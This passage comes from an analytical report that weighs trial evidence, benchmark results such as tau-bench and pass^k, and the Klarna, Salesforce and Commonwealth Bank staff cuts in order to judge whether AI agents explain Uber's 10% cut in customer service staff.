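The older chatbot already closed 63.3% of conversations, so the increase to 80.8% is a better measure of what T-Tech's AI agent contributed than 80.8% alone. The agent still saved a lot of work, but a company that has already automated simple contacts with fixed rules, as Uber has for some cancellation fees, has less to gain from one.

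The trial also supports Yethadka's argument about fragmented processes. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in human workers' replies against the documents and records available to the AI agent. They could not fully verify about a quarter, often because the agent had no access to the relevant customer record. T-Tech used the gaps to improve its documents and tools.

### The contacts left for people

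AI agents can reduce the number of conversations that reach human workers by more than they reduce the workers' workload. In T-Tech's referral trial, the share of conversations that needed a human fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but the average worker time across all conversations fell by only 34%. If automated conversations took no worker time, the remaining ones took about 26% longer on average than before, probably because the AI agent had handled the easier ones.

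The other T-Tech trial had a similar result. The AI agent completed 45% of sessions alone and helped with the rest, but workers' time fell by only 39%. A company that cut staff in proportion to the share of contacts it had automated would therefore cut too many people.

Counting an AI system's replies can be misleading too. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared two versions of a support assistant in a randomised test with about 2,700 users. The new version offered to connect the user to a human in 2.5% of its replies, compared with 9.6% for the old one. But the rate at which users actually reached a human barely changed, from 8.6% to 8.2%, so the new version saved workers little or no effort.

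The T-Tech and Alibaba agents all worked in text. Wang and colleagues cite another team's 2023 experiment with phone calls, in which a voice system reduced complaints in some cases. When the system failed to recognise speech, more customers needed a human and their experience got worse. Speech technology has changed a lot since then, so the experiment is a poor guide to the voice agents of 2026.

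Much of Uber's support also deals with service failures, such as a missing meal. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) in which AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but performed poorly when the company had to make up for an earlier failure. This finding gives reason to expect AI to do worse with Uber's complaints than with T-Tech's questions about rewards.

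Companies also choose which trials to publish. T-Tech staff wrote both T-Tech papers, and an Alibaba employee co-wrote each Alibaba paper. Companies with disappointing AI agents have little reason to write about them, so the published savings are probably higher than average.

### Tests with simulated customers

Trials with real customers are slow and can do harm if the AI makes mistakes, so developers also use simulations. The best-known is *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), which researchers at the AI company Sierra developed (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). One language model plays a customer with a particular goal, such as returning part of an order. The AI agent being tested must talk to this customer, look up and change records, and follow a written company policy.

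The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and its replies contain all the information the customer needed. An agent fails if it refunds the wrong item or gives a refund the policy forbids, no matter how polite it is or how happy the customer is.

*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, τ²-bench, which added telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. For example, the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their phone. Uber has similar problems, such as a driver whose app will not let them go online. Another successor, τ-Knowledge, by Shi and colleagues (2026), tests agents that have to work from unstructured documents, which are closer to Uber's support material.

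The tests have flaws. According to *J-tau* (2026), which introduced a Japanese version, some of the original tasks still have no solution or more than one right answer, and the method for combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. A real customer may leave out the order number, change the subject or lie about a missing item.

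### Repeated attempts and pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k because an average success rate does not show whether an AI agent will handle the same problem the same way each time. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work such as writing code, where someone can pick the best attempt, but a customer normally gets only one attempt.

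If an AI agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. For a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to succeed on about 98.7% of attempts.

Two agents with the same average can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Their pass^8 scores would be 43% and 90%, respectively. A company would find the second agent much easier to use because it could learn which tasks the agent fails on and send those to people, which it could not do with the first agent's random failures.

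In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its pass^8 score on the retail tasks was below 25%. Companies have since moved to much stronger models, but researchers still use the pass^k measure. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, reports it for one to four attempts on all three types of τ²-bench task.

Tests on companies' own support records give some idea of how 2026 systems perform. Borovkov and colleagues asked general models to predict a support worker's next action in T-Tech's software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the right kind of action 48% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 43%, compared with 79% for a much smaller model that T-Tech trained on its own records. The test is harsh because there is often more than one reasonable next step.

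Stoianov and colleagues tested models on 500 past conversations that the scripted chatbot had failed to handle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 addressed the customer's need in 86% of cases, but an AI judge found an unsupported claim or a broken rule in 17.5% of its written answers. The smaller model that T-Tech trained and later deployed made such mistakes in 8.6% of its answers, but addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of cases.

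This difference in usefulness almost disappeared in a nine-day randomised trial with real customers, where GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without a human and T-Tech's model closed 84.4%. Another version, which T-Tech had trained to write more like its human workers, looked more helpful in the tests on past conversations but closed only 78.6% in the trial. A good score in a simulation is therefore a reason to run a trial, but too weak a basis for deciding how many people to employ.

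### How much labour Uber would need

These results can be used to estimate how much AI would have to achieve before Uber could employ fewer support workers. The number of support workers a company needs is the number of contacts divided by the number each worker can handle. Uber's trips rose by 20% from a year earlier to 3.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Uber (2026). Suppose contacts also rose by 20%.

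If contacts rose by 20% and an AI assistant raised output per worker by 15%, as in *Generative AI at Work*, Uber would still need 4% more labour than before (1.20 ÷ 1.15 = 1.04). For Uber to cut labour by 10%, each worker would have to handle 33% more contacts (1.20 ÷ 0.90 = 1.33).

The table applies the same growth in contacts to the savings that different companies measured.

| Evidence | Saving in support workers' time | Labour needed if contacts rise 20% |
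|---|---|---|
| Uber's COTA assistant, 2018 | 10% | 8% more |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, assistant | 13% (15% more output) | 4% more |
| Stoianov and colleagues, AI agent replacing a scripted chatbot | 30% | 16% less |
| Borovkov and colleagues, AI agent compared with humans alone | 39% | 27% less |

On these figures, the measured gains from assistants are too small to explain a 10% cut in front-line work at a company growing this fast. AI agents could explain it only if they worked on a large share of contacts. If Uber achieved T-Tech's 39% saving on some of its support work and nothing on the rest, the work with savings would have to make up about 64% of the total to explain the cut. Published signs of how widely Uber had deployed its AI agents suggest that it was well short of that share in July.

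To cut labour by 10%, Uber would need AI to settle an additional 25% of contacts on its own, if the remaining contacts took as long as before. If they took 26% longer, as in T-Tech's referral trial, the share would rise to about 40%.

The weakest assumption is that contacts grow with trips. Uber may have fixed some of the faults that cause complaints, which would make contacts grow more slowly than trips. If contacts did not grow at all, a 10% cut would require a gain of only 11% per worker, which the assistant in *Generative AI at Work* would have achieved. Faster help could also make contacts grow faster, because people might start reporting small problems they used to put up with.

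The calculation also omits the fact that Uber's staffing in early 2026 already reflected some of the gains from assistants. The company has used COTA since 2018 and automatic summaries since at least 2024. A 15% gain also happens only once, while the number of trips keeps growing. If trips grew 20% a year, that growth would offset the gain in about nine months.

Uber could also have made the 10% cut without any gain in output per support worker, by moving work to contractors or by cutting managers and analysts.

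High turnover in contact centres is one reason to think that many of the jobs Uber cut were not front-line ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that about 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring would lose a tenth of its support workers in about two months without dismissing anyone. Uber's employees may stay much longer than the industry average, and the company may not have wanted to wait. But if AI had simply reduced the need for people to answer contacts, Uber could probably have shrunk its workforce more cheaply and quietly by not replacing those who left.

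## Other companies that cut customer service staff and cited AI

CX Dive and CX Today both discussed Uber's cut alongside earlier ones at other companies, including Klarna and Salesforce. Klarna and Salesforce published figures for what their AI did, and a union dispute revealed some of the facts about the cuts at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Outsiders can therefore check these companies' claims more fully than Uber's.

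### Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers pay later, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time support workers. In its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, customers settled their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human support workers. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

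The figure of 700 is believable. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or around 2,600 people working 160 hours a month if they took one chat at a time. But chat agents usually handle several chats at once, and 700 agents could have handled this volume by averaging just under four at a time.

Many later articles, including CX Dive's on Uber and Salesforce's on its own workforce, say Klarna laid off these workers and then rehired them. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave a different account at the time. In the CBS News interview *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, he said Klarna employed no support workers itself and bought the service from large outside firms. It had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for these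 firms and what it now expected to pay them. Klarna had laid off around 800 employees in 2022, but he said none of them worked in customer service.

Klarna had no support workers of its own to dismiss. Some outsourced workers may well have lost their jobs when Klarna ordered less work, but Klarna did not say what happened to them.

The interview also shows that the share of chats an assistant handles can overstate how much labour it replaces. Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of chats but replaced only about 23% of the labour (700 of 3,000). Support workers presumably also dealt with phone calls and emails, and the assistant probably took the easiest chats. T-Tech's trials showed a similar but smaller gap.

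In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting human support workers again, for what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type" workforce whose members log on when they want. He said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant struggled with complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped. Both could be right, since average satisfaction across millions of chats, many of them simple, can hold steady even if the difficult ones go badly. Leggett also wondered whether Klarna had played up its savings to look good before listing its shares in September 2025.

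Siemiatkowski later conceded part of the criticism, saying on a podcast that Klarna had "focused too much on cost", Mitchell (2026) reported in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*. Klarna was now inviting its keenest customers to work part-time from home, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He also said that nobody at Klarna had lost their job to the assistant, because the company had reduced outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled.

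Klarna did not scale back the assistant while it hired people. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time support workers and had saved $60 million. Fortune (2026) gave the number of workers as 800 the following February, probably because of rounding. He expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody, its staff would fall below 2,000 in two years, so his forecast allows for a good deal of hiring.

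Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $57 million, up 18% from a year earlier. The value of purchases through Klarna also rose by 18%, while the number of active customers rose by 8%. These figures don't refute the claimed saving of $60 million, which is measured against what Klarna would have spent without the assistant. The assistant was also already working in 2025, so its initial saving would not show up in a comparison between 2025 and 2026. But the accounts show no sign that support kept getting cheaper, and Klarna doesn't report support costs separately from those of other operations.

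Klarna has also credited AI for a 49% fall in its headcount since late 2022. This is weak evidence of AI's effect on customer service jobs, because Klarna's headcount did not include its customer service agents when it launched its AI assistant.

By late 2026 Klarna was using both people and AI, and it was still adding AI features for customers. Its German press release of 17 November, *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026), advertised an assistant for returns, restaurant bookings and shopping. The same day, Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026) reported that Klarna's third quarter was better than expected, though its shares had fallen from $40 at the listing to $13.63. The share price is a poor measure of the assistant because Klarna's profits depend mostly on payments and lending.

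### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, including an AI agent called Agentforce that it also uses to answer questions on its own help site. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the AI agent had handled about 1.5 million conversations and the human support workers about the same number in total, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

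Salesforce's reduction was 44%, which ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* rounded up to almost 50%. Even a 44% cut is hard to explain from the conversation figures. Salesforce later said that Agentforce resolved 63% of customers' questions, apparently without a human. If that rate applied to the first 1.5 million conversations, the AI agent had resolved about 950,000, just under a third of the 3 million total. It may also have shortened some of the conversations it passed on to people, and Salesforce may have had other reasons for wanting a smaller team.

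Conversations may have been a small part of the job for Salesforce's support workers. Agentforce had been answering questions for between six months and a year. Dividing the conversations handled by humans over that period among a team of 5,000 to 9,000 gives only one or two per person each working day, compared with about 19 at Uber. Many of Salesforce's support workers are engineers who solve technical problems for business customers, so percentages from their work are hard to apply to complaints about food deliveries.

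Salesforce's account of what happened to the 4,000 jobs is incomplete. Soon after the podcast, the company told journalists that it had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and customer success. In 2026 it said that some support engineers had retrained for these jobs during working hours and that it had left other support jobs unfilled. "Hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, so more than 3,000 of the jobs must have gone in some other way. If people left and Salesforce didn't replace them, a third of the team departed within about a year, which would be a lot for skilled staff, some of whom had been in support for seven or eight years. CX Dive wrote that Salesforce had laid off customer service staff, which could explain some of the rest. Contractors could also explain some of it, if Benioff included them in the 9,000.

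Salesforce's account changed more in tone than in its facts. Benioff was promoting a product when he told potential buyers that it had let him employ far fewer people. In the later article, under the heading "Reshaping, Not Reducing", Salesforce stressed new careers and wrote that the support team had shrunk "through attrition and redeployment". It also said it had hired thousands of people elsewhere.

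Salesforce's figures have had little outside scrutiny. Mitchell cited one former employee's social media post that accused Benioff of lying and called the AI "not ready for primetime". By the time of the 2026 article, Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations. Salesforce had not announced that it was rebuilding the support team, so this is the one well-known case where a large cut seems to have lasted.

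### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, began using a voice bot to talk to callers on its customer inquiries line. In July it said it no longer needed 45 of the people who answered those calls. In *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the Finance Sector Union counted 90 job cuts in total and accused the bank of both automating work and sending it overseas. Reuters (2025) reported that the bank had confirmed the 45 cuts as part of a shift towards AI.

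The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Even if that figure was correct, it would have justified cutting 45 jobs only if each person answered no more than about nine calls a day. At Uber's rate of about 19 contacts per person a day, 2,000 calls are a week's work for 21 people. Bank calls may take longer than Uber's contacts, and the bank may have expected the bot to improve.

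The union's members disputed the claim, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union said the bank would not disclose its call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it had apologised to the staff. The staff could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave with a payment.

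The Finance Sector Union deserves much of the credit for the reversal, because its members could see how busy the phones were and the tribunal gave it a way to raise this. Its account still needs some care. The union's *WIN* reported that managers had admitted overlooking that calls would keep rising for months, but the bank's statement was vaguer and did not mention calls. In a 2026 pay campaign, the union said the 45 workers were "made redundant" after training the chatbots that replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier announcement that they could stay.

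The voice bot may have removed 2,000 calls a week while something else brought in more. If so, the bot worked, and the bank's mistake was its forecast of demand. Uber could also misjudge demand, because its trips are growing by 16% to 20% a year.

The 45 jobs were about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, and the bank kept cutting jobs after the reversal. It cut about 300 in February 2026, most notably in technology, according to The Australia Today's *Major Aussie bank cuts 300 jobs after $5bn profit*. The bank said that AI was not the reason. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported that more technology staff lost their jobs later in the year. By November the bank was on course to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, and a parliamentary committee had called the heads of Australia's four biggest banks to explain their use of AI and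 overseas labour, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The bank was also expanding its use of an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

### Verizon and the company-wide cuts

CX Dive named Verizon, the American phone company, among companies that had laid off customer service staff in the past year while moving to greater use of AI. It did not report how many support workers Verizon had laid off or how many contacts the AI was handling, so there is too little information to compare Verizon with Uber.

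Several companies cited AI for cuts across their whole workforce. Moon noted that the software company Oracle cut 21,000 jobs, citing its adoption of AI. The project management software company Monday.com cut 20% of its staff as it focused more on AI, and the payments company Block also gave AI as a reason for a company-wide cut. Some of these jobs were probably in support, which is why CX Dive included Oracle in its list. But the totals also cover engineers, salespeople and managers, so they are very weak evidence of whether AI can answer customers.

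### Why the well-known cases are a poor sample

Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank became well known because of their particular circumstances, so they may not be typical. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to investors. Salesforce was selling its AI agent to other companies, and more than 12,500 of them were building on it by September 2025. The bank's mistake came to light because its staff's union was willing to go to a tribunal. A company that quietly cuts the hours it orders from contractors by 5%, or restores them six months later, is unlikely to appear in the news.

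Selective reporting can distort how often these cuts appear to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies cut support jobs because of AI, and 100 later reverse the cuts. Reversals make better stories, so journalists report one in five of them but only one in fifty of the cuts that last. Readers would then see 20 reversals and 18 lasting cuts, and might conclude that about half of such cuts fail when the true rate is one in ten. If companies mostly publicised their successes instead, the cuts would appear to fail less often than they do.

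Journalists also reuse the same few cases. In 2025, Leggett called Klarna a "poster child" for AI gone wrong, and she did so again when she commented on Uber in July 2026. That November, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) featured Klarna, about 18 months after the company had started recruiting people. The other main example was Ford, where the AI checked quality and did not deal with customers. Several articles about rehiring can therefore describe one company's experience, and Klarna had not employed the workers it supposedly rehired.

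Companies that adopt AI without cutting jobs get even less attention. Mitchell mentioned ServiceNow, a rival of Salesforce, only because critics had used it as a contrast. ServiceNow had kept its headcount steady while its AI diverted 75% of support queries from human workers, compared with 63% at Salesforce. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but the example shows that a company can automate most of its support queries without cutting jobs. Gartner's surveys, in which about a fifth of customer service organisations had cut staff because of AI, are a better guide to how common such cuts are.

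### Uber beside the other three

The cases are still useful for seeing what Uber left out.

| Company | Was AI handling contacts when the jobs went? | Figures published | Outsourced support workers | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Yes, two-thirds of chats | Conversations, duration, repeat inquiries and savings | They were the only ones affected | Partly; it recruited people again but kept the assistant |
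| Salesforce | Yes, about half of conversations | Staff numbers, conversations and resolution rate | Unclear whether the 9,000 included any | No |
| Commonwealth Bank | Yes, for a month or so | One figure for calls, which staff disputed | Not among the 45 | Yes, within about a month |
| Uber | Yes, but probably a small share | Only the 10% | Not in the 10% | No sign of it by early December 2026 |

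Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank all said that AI had already reduced the work, and each gave at least one supporting number. Yethadka said that Uber needed a simpler organisation before it could get the full benefit of AI, which is a more modest claim and much harder to test. The Commonwealth Bank had said that calls were falling, which its staff could contradict. Uber's staff could report a record number of contacts without contradicting anything in the published parts of her memo.

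Klarna and Salesforce had a commercial reason to advertise what their AI could do, while Uber doesn't sell customer service software. But Uber gave investors figures for AI in engineering that summer and none for support, which suggests that its AI agents were still handling a much smaller share of contacts than Salesforce's, which handled about half.

A reversal at Uber would be hard to detect, because the company never disclosed the size of its customer service division and could buy more hours from contractors instead of rehiring. The company-wide cut in September makes a return to the old staffing level unlikely for now, even if the quality of support declines.

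Klarna is the closest comparison for the contractors who make up most of Uber's support network. Its need for outsourced support workers fell by about 23%, with no layoffs at Klarna itself. The same reduction among Uber's roughly 40,000 support workers would affect more than 9,000 people, most of them employed by other companies.
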